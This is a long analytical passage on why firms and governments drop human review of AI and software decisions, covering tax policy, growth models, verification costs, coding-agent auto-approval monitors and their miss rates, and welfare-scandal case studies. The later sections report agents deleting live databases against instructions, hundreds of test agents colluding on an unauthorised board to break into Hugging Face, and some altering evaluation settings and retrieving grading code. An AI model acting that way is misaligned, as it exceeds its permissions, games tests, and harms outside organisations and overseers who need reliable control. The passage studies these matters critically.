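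Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects the claim that the tax code favors machines over workers. Firms deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two equally. In Michel's view, the only important difference left is the payroll tax on employers, and economists generally assume that workers bear most of it through lower pay.

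This is a good objection as far as the employer's own accounts go. It is stronger for rented AI, because the firm deducts the monthly bill just as it deducts wages. But Acemoglu and his co-authors compared the total tax on work with the total tax on investment, including what workers and investors pay. If wages don't fall enough to offset a payroll tax, the employer bears part of it. Economist Eric Zwick's *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”* (2020) leaves open a different question, how much weight automation should have beside the other aims of tax policy. The tax system probably encourages some automation, but it looks like a minor reason for dropping human review.

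Newer proposals would tax AI directly. Fortune (2026) reported on a bill in Congress to tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Its rates would start at 2% or 3%, depending on the calculation method, and rise with unemployment. Choi and Connell, in a paper excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2026), warn that a fixed AI tax would do great harm if AI raised the demand for workers. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise.

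Neither plan does much to encourage human oversight. The insurer would pay roughly the same token tax whether or not a clerk checked the result, so the tax wouldn't affect its decision about whether to have one check, though it might persuade the insurer to go back to settling claims by hand.

### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, discussed taxes as one part of a broader argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). AI that imitates people can replace them, while AI that extends what people can do makes their work more valuable. Brynjolfsson thought engineers, executives and policymakers all had excessive incentives to pursue AI that imitates people. The trap is that workers lose bargaining power and political influence as machines replace them, and then have little means of changing the direction of the technology.

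Brynjolfsson illustrated the tax problem with two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe corporate tax, but the first also generates payroll and income taxes. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that Brynjolfsson has since suggested that correcting this imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing.

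Governments have a financial reason to prefer AI that works alongside people over AI that replaces them. Iselin and Nunn, excerpted on TaxProf Blog (2026), estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income. Even so, governments would collect more from rapid automation than from slow growth.

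Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, also think that companies underinvest in AI that extends human judgement. They blame misaligned incentives among firms and developers, a tendency to stay on an established path, and a widespread ideology in favour of automation. The Hamilton Project also published their remedies, which include a tax system that treats hiring and training people more like buying equipment and software.

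If managers automate out of ideology, and would have made as much money with a tool that helps workers, then the trend is a choice, and they could have afforded to keep people involved. But AI that helps workers doesn't guarantee human oversight. An insurer could give its clerks an excellent drafting tool and set quotas so high that they send every draft without reading it. Another insurer could automate most of its claims and employ a small, well-paid team to check the dangerous ones. The second insurer would have replaced more workers but may well have better oversight.

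### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Tool AI looks much more expensive at the scale of whole economies. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, modelled two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World, AI agents can multiply and can replace workers and researchers.

The model makes output depend on capital (*K*), technology (*A*) and labour. Tool World has only human workers (*L*), while Agent World also has *N* agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people:

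Tool World: Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A·(L + ωN))^(1−α)

The number of agents grows with spending on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. Technology improves as researchers produce ideas, which become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. An AI tool makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while an agent can replace one to twenty researchers.

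Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The median gap was 2.6 percentage points. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, because agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power.

By 2045, the average Agent World economy was 3.55 times as large as the average Tool World economy. Sytsma's web summary and full report both round this to 3.6, though the full report elsewhere gives it as three times and nearly four times. A few runs with explosive growth greatly raise the average. At the median growth rates, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, the Agent World economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years.

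Much of the gap comes from how Sytsma defined the two worlds, as the report acknowledges. In Tool World, the slow growth of the human workforce still limits output growth, and AI raises output only by helping researchers. A drafting model that let each clerk handle twice as many claims would therefore add nothing to output unless it also sped up research.

By contrast, nearly all the assumptions about Agent World are favourable. Sytsma assumes that alignment succeeds, meaning that agents reliably do what people want. The model also leaves out mass unemployment and political backlash, and it treats human and AI labour as perfect substitutes. In the insurer example, this would mean that agents make no harmful errors and nobody needs to pay for checks. Sytsma acknowledges these assumptions and presents the result as an upper bound.

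In runs where agents made up less than 25% of researchers, Agent World grew barely faster than Tool World. Where they made up at least 90%, its annual growth was more than 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Sytsma suggests that keeping people in much of the research workforce could forfeit most of the gain. But the runs with the most agents are also those in which agents are cheapest and most capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping human researchers.

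Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost output, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, since preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

A company or government might not make the same trade, because safety benefits everyone while the actor that holds back bears much of the cost. In the model, if agents can multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion for each month. Anyone who believes even a fraction of that figure will find delay hard to accept. However, the model covers a single economy, so it can't show how much a country would lose to a rival by waiting. It also doesn't include a scenario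 in which agents do most of the work under good human oversight, and many companies would want to know what that option is worth.

### Why checking stays expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory around the cost of verifying AI's work, which RAND left out. More computing power and data make tasks cheaper to automate, but verification still needs human time and experience, so its cost falls much more slowly, if at all. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows.

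They write the cost of verifying a task as:

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the true result to appear, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programmer may learn within seconds that code doesn't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet. Experienced reviewers can often recognise a mistake before the result appears, but they cost more. A clerk paid $40 an hour who takes six minutes to review a claim costs $4 per claim, while an expert paid $160 an hour who takes two minutes costs $5.33.

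Catalini and his co-authors sort tasks by whether automation and verification are affordable. If both are, a firm can safely use AI and check the results. If only automation is affordable, the task falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms have a reason to use AI for these tasks without checking its work, because they keep the savings and other people bear much of the risk. This is the same problem as the insurer's, and Catalini and his co-authors predict that it will spread to more tasks.

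As AI gets cheaper, dropping review also gives a business a larger competitive advantage. If the AI costs the insurer $10 a claim, a reviewed claim costs $15.20, including the clerk's check and the errors the clerk misses, and dropping review cuts that by about 14%. If the AI's price falls to 10 cents, a reviewed claim costs $5.30, and dropping review cuts it by more than 40%. The saving is $2.20 in both cases, but a 40% price cut would probably win far more customers. Gwern similarly argued that the delay from a human step matters more as everything around it speeds up.

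The theory fits the early pattern of adoption fairly well. The first popular AI products wrote chat replies, made images and produced short pieces of code, all of which people can judge quickly. But the claim that verification will remain a human bottleneck is partly a matter of definition. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test on code, the model counts that check as ordinary execution, so the category of human verification includes only what machines can't yet check. The theory largely assumes an answer to the important question of how fast that category shrinks.

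Companies can also use a second AI as the reviewer. If it costs 5 cents a claim and catches 20% of the errors, it is worth 60 cents a claim to the insurer. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the first system's blind spots and give false confidence. That risk is a good reason to measure what the second system catches, but not to do without it. In the example, 0.8% of claims would still contain an error. A clerk who caught 60% of those would prevent $4.80 of total harm per claim at a cost of $4, so adding the clerk would still benefit society.

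Firms may keep human review of long or difficult jobs out of self-interest. If an agent gets a week-long engineering job wrong half of the time and a mistake costs the firm $20,000, a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes saves an average of $6,000 per job. Few firms would skip that check to save a day of an engineer's time. The pressure to remove reviewers is greatest where errors are rare and each one costs the firm little but costs someone else a lot.

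### Reasons to keep people deciding

A firm that removes a reviewer may also lose information. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Susan Athey and her co-authors about giving AI formal authority over an organisation's decisions. If the AI will usually decide anyway, employees have less reason to learn about the case. The organisation may therefore do better by leaving the decision to a person, even when the AI predicts more accurately. It may even choose not to make the AI more reliable, because people would be tempted to stop paying attention if the system were very reliable.

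At the insurer, a clerk who decides claims might phone a plumber about a strange invoice and discover that the plumber has been overcharging for months. A clerk who only monitors the AI's payments has much less reason to call. The insurer should count such discoveries as part of the benefit of review. If they are worth more than $2.20 a claim on average, they close the gap, and the insurer keeps the clerk.

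Giving people authority over a decision can motivate them to gather information, but this is a reason to keep human review only if they know or can find out things that the AI doesn't. The argument is fairly convincing for a loan officer who visits a business, and much weaker for someone who reads the same files as the model. It also depends on the person having real authority to decide. A clerk who clicks an approval button in a process that the AI effectively controls wouldn't have much reason to look for more information.

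Review can also maintain skills. People learn to recognise bad decisions partly by making routine ones, so a firm that automates all its junior work may later have nobody who can check the AI. Catalini and his co-authors call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly where AI mostly replaced work, and held steady or grew where it mostly assisted people. This is consistent with a shrinking supply of future reviewers, but it doesn't yet show that firms are short of them.

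Experts who remain may help make themselves unnecessary, because their corrections to an AI can become training data for the next version. The insurer has good reason to pay for this work at first, since it reduces the error rate. But as *p* falls, so does the value of further review, and the insurer may let its experts go while the AI still makes errors that only they would recognise.

A single company has limited reason to prevent this. If the insurer pays junior clerks to practise on claims that the AI could settle, some of them will later leave for a competitor. The competitor gets a trained reviewer without paying for the training, and in the meantime it can charge lower prices.

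## 2022–2026: How chatbots became agents and people checked fewer of their steps

Programming is the best place to see what happens to human review once AI does most of the work. Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools record who wrote, reviewed and approved each change. In Anthropic's sample of about a million agent actions from businesses that use its models, nearly half were in software engineering.

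### From suggesting a line to taking on a job

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched its assistant Copilot in June 2022. The first version suggested code as a programmer typed. After ChatGPT appeared that November, programmers also asked chatbots to explain code or find errors, and copied the useful parts into their own files. Both products were Tool AI, since their suggestions had no effect until a person used them.

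*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the agents that followed into two generations. "Sync" agents, which spread from early 2025, can edit many files, run the code and correct their own mistakes while a programmer watches and approves the changes. "Async" agents take on a whole task. GitHub introduced one in May 2025 that programmers can assign to a bug as they would a colleague. It works on a remote computer and notifies the programmer when it has finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

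Developers also changed how they described their products. Copilot helped people write code faster, but by 2026 companies were selling the freedom to do something else while an agent wrote it. Anthropic wrote in its March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that with the older, more cautious settings "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) wrote that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or many run in parallel. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning.

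One person can now direct a team of agents. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody could have approved every step, but the computer check made that unnecessary. Few other jobs can be checked so easily and reliably.

### Less oversight, or better-placed oversight?

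In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

The longest runs also became longer. Anthropic measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of runs went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That time then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also giving more freedom to models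 they already had. This fits Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is partly a separate decision from capability.

The obvious interpretation is that people check less as they get used to an agent. Data from Anthropic's business customers also suggests this. People were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

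Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently from new ones. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than people interrupted it.

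The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they first appear. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and some came from users who had got enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may have been unusual from the start, too. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

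Choosing between the two interpretations requires knowing how many dangerous actions people stop. Anthropic tested this later in the year, after building a replacement for human approval.

### Approval fatigue and the AI that approves

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop examining them. The high acceptance rate alone isn't proof of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too. But some users had turned off the requests completely, using a setting whose name includes "dangerously skip permissions". CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61%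 still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

A safer way to avoid the requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't reach anything important. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new ability, and much useful work requires access to the outside. Anthropic therefore built "auto mode", which has a second AI approve the actions:

1. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval.
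2. Most other actions go to the reviewing AI. It sees the user's messages and the actions themselves but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
3. A quick first check stops anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one stopped.
4. If the reviewer still objects, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

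Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

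Hardly anyone seems to have been checking each step. By August, users were accepting 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Almost half of active command-line users had also written rules that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

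Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

The testers' own projects were not at risk, so the experiment may understate how careful people are at work. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers with long sessions may have differed from the others. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, and 110 would have got past both.

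However, those six are a poor estimate of what people could contribute if the system asked them less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to decide.

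Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

The programmer Willison (2026) accepted that automatic approval was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent evidence about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison doubted that any automatic reviewer could stop an agent from installing a malicious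 package that seemed to be a normal part of the project.

Other companies made similar changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported that OpenAI's version made Codex stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In their illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A second AI reviewed the other 720 and refused seven, only three of which reached a person. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar system at Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, and also say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests. GitHub made AI approval generally available in Copilot on 26 October 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*, 2026).

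Cursor made automatic review the default for new users. Anthropic did the same for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. These are unusually clear cases of companies deciding how much oversight to keep. A programmer who never opens the settings is now a human on the loop rather than in the loop, and may not have chosen that role.

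### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Shorter sessions and fewer requests might fix approval fatigue, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents also does deeper damage by gradually eroding the skills that oversight needs. The paper builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, yet they must take over in the rare and difficult cases that demand the most skill.

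Mitchell and her co-authors begin by arguing that agents overload their users. A user is trying to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

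People who mostly watch then lose track of what is going on. Programmers in the same study became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems in it. After that, people's skills decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation and AI use that found weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of professional skills, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

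Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI on people's reactions, and a tired overseer tends to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking. The researchers don't show that this has happened with agents. Their closest evidence is that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily.

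The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Anthropic's experiment supports them too, since its testers did worse as the requests accumulated. But fatigue, unlike lost skill, may pass after a night's sleep. Essay writing is also very different from judging whether a command will delete a database. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more than beginners do, which would be surprising if they were quickly losing the ability to supervise, though the data covers only a few months. A better test would follow the same programmers for several years and occasionally plant errors for them to find.

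One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They add that AI is improving too fast for people to catch up, and that some improvements make oversight harder. For example, Yin and colleagues found that training models to reason better also led them to invent or misuse software tools more often. The first reply is convincing. The second depends on whether better agents make fewer serious errors overall, and Yin and colleagues' finding covers only one kind of error.

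Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that people seldom study explanations closely and that explanations can create unwarranted trust. A better interface also can't help someone who has been approving actions for too many hours.

Others expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI reliably does what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training AI on human preferences relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

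Mitchell and colleagues would use automated checks to support human reviewers, and they say less about having a second AI do the checking, which is the approach the companies chose. They also want to change the reviewers' working conditions. People would review related actions as a group, and sometimes record their own view before seeing the AI's. Employers would plant known errors, rotate staff, have them practise without AI and stop rewarding them for output alone. Some of these measures are cheap, but most slow the work down, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Companies that market their products as needing fewer interruptions have little reason to add more unless customers ask for them.

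### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Programmers who let an agent act freely can still check its code when it finishes. They usually do this through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before adding it to the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

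The company reached its target in the tenth month. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use. The more cautious estimate is that AI had raised output per developer by nearly 50% by April 2026, and that the rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
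| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. These figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share of the total also rose, from 11% to 32%.

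He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. By the condition for when review is worthwhile, the company may have been right to drop the missing reviews if they would have caught little. But these measures can miss security flaws, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

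The officer chose the output target, which didn't cover review. Much of the decline in review seems to have been unplanned, as busy reviewers approved more changes without comment and the company's measure of success didn't reflect this. But late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which must have been a deliberate choice. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

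Demirer and colleagues found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Code-completion tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects, and software releases rose by only 30%.

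Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate async agents' effect on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. It is fairer to compare 140% more commits with 30% more releases, and that gap is still large.

To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with further work, much of it human. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and everything else stays the same, then:

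growth factor at the next stage = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *θ* is how strongly a stage's output initially responds to the amount of work coming in, and *σ* is how easily that work can substitute for effort at the stage itself. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for people's work on it. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

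Review is one of several human steps that could cause this. Developers also have to test and polish a product and work out what customers want. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total app use, which could mean that the extra apps were poor or that people were slow to discover them. Buyers should therefore not be too impressed by Anthropic's claim that auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, because the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the amount of useful software.

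A company with this bottleneck can hire more reviewers or make their work easier, but letting more code through without them is usually quicker.

### Accidents, break-ins and a lawsuit

*「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes several early accidents that happened during ordinary work and were collected by the software company Docker. An agent made by Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in a live database, although its user had told it eleven times not to change anything. At Amazon, an engineer asked an agent to fix a minor bug in a service that tracks customers' cloud spending. The agent decided to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. Both agents had the access they needed to do this damage. The Replit user could give the agent instructions but had no power to stop it,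 and Sterz and colleagues treat that power as a basic condition of oversight.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

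Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, but judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered other companies' systems during tests.

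These were cybersecurity tests, so they don't show how often a coding agent would break into something during normal work. But they expose a weakness in relying on boundaries instead of approvals. In OpenAI's example of automatic review, nearly 93% of actions go unreviewed because they take place inside a sandbox. That is sensible only while the sandbox works, and in these tests the isolation failed at several leading companies within a few months. These failures harmed the outside organisations whose systems the agents entered.

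OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November 2026, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins damages or forces OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards, the company will have to pay for some of the risk its tests imposed on others.

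## 2015–2026: Governments give administrative decisions to software

When a government department stops checking its software's decisions, the reason usually has less to do with competition and more to do with politics than it would at an insurer or a software company. No rival can undercut the department, and people can't take their benefit claims elsewhere if it makes mistakes. Two disasters, in Australia and the Netherlands, began years before ChatGPT and involved much simpler software than today's agents.

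### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover welfare payments that the government thought it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

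Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would record their income as A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when they had no work. The software would then calculate that they owed money.

Compliance officers used to check such discrepancies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the scheme's online system calculated debts and notified people of them (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). Anyone who received a notice had to prove that it was wrong.

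Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, which is roughly A$4,000 each. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices testified to the commission. The commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

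The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, an article on the political party's website, gives an estimate of A$1.5 billion for the expected savings. It adds that averaging had produced debts 13% higher than manual calculation in a 2014 pilot.

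The insurer loses at least some money when its software makes a mistake, but an overstated debt brought money in for the Australian government, or at least looked like a saving in the budget. *F* was therefore negative in the earlier formula for when review is worth its cost. Until the errors became a scandal, reviewers could not have saved the government money, however little they were paid.

Robodebt meets the three tests for a deliberate choice by the government. The department and the minister had the authority to decide, staff could calculate debts by hand, and no competitor was forcing them to stop doing so. It is less clear how much ministers knew. According to the Greens, officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the law didn't allow averaging. The commission recommended that the versions of future budget proposals given to ministers include any such advice, which suggests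 that ministers had been able to approve a scheme without seeing the legal advice about it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. The model used machine learning to determine which signals to look for. It ran from April 2013 to July 2020 and gave high risk scores to people on low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*. It also used nationality as a risk factor, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* explains.

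DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Some had only made minor mistakes, such as sending documents late.

It is harder to say when anyone removed a human check in this case, because the model scored applications while laws and officials largely determined what happened to the parents. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports a parliamentary inquiry's findings that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help filling in forms, while stricter fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more harshly. A clerk who helps a parent with a form can also catch errors before they lead to an accusation, so the cuts may have removed a human check without anyone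 recognising it as one.

An earlier parliamentary committee had found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges all played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The affair looks more like drift than a single choice, although someone did choose to treat nationality as a risk. The software was only one cause. The harsh rules would have hurt parents even if officials had picked the cases by hand, but the model directed suspicion at people who were poor or foreign.

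### "AI is no longer a tool"

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a much broader plan, under which AI agents would take over 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, he wrote that "AI is no longer a tool" and would be an "executive partner" that analyses, decides and acts.

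The state news agency WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new approach. Sheikh Mohammed's post also listed quality of implementation, but speed is easier to measure, so a minister who keeps a slow human check for good reasons may appear to be falling behind.

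In May, the Cabinet told each minister or agency head to lead a team that would convert at least half of their organisation's services and operations. It also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 employees, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). By June, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs aimed to convert 75% of its own work and had an award for its three best agents, according to WAM's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership’s vision* (2026).

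The official language then became more cautious. On 9 August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using AI in strategy and policymaking. Its guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables" (WAM, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). Al Bayan's Arabic report on the workshop, *"مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي" يعزز جاهزية تفعيل الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), uses the official Arabic term for agentic AI, which literally means "assistive AI".

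On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a full strategy. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes the 50% target as a move to "models supported by Agentic AI", which is weaker wording than April's. The strategy also aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half and to improve the accuracy and quality of results by 90%, though the 90% figure means little without a starting point. It includes FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies will develop and run their agents. Two days later, the government named 17 partners for FedAI, including the Emirati AI company G42, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business.

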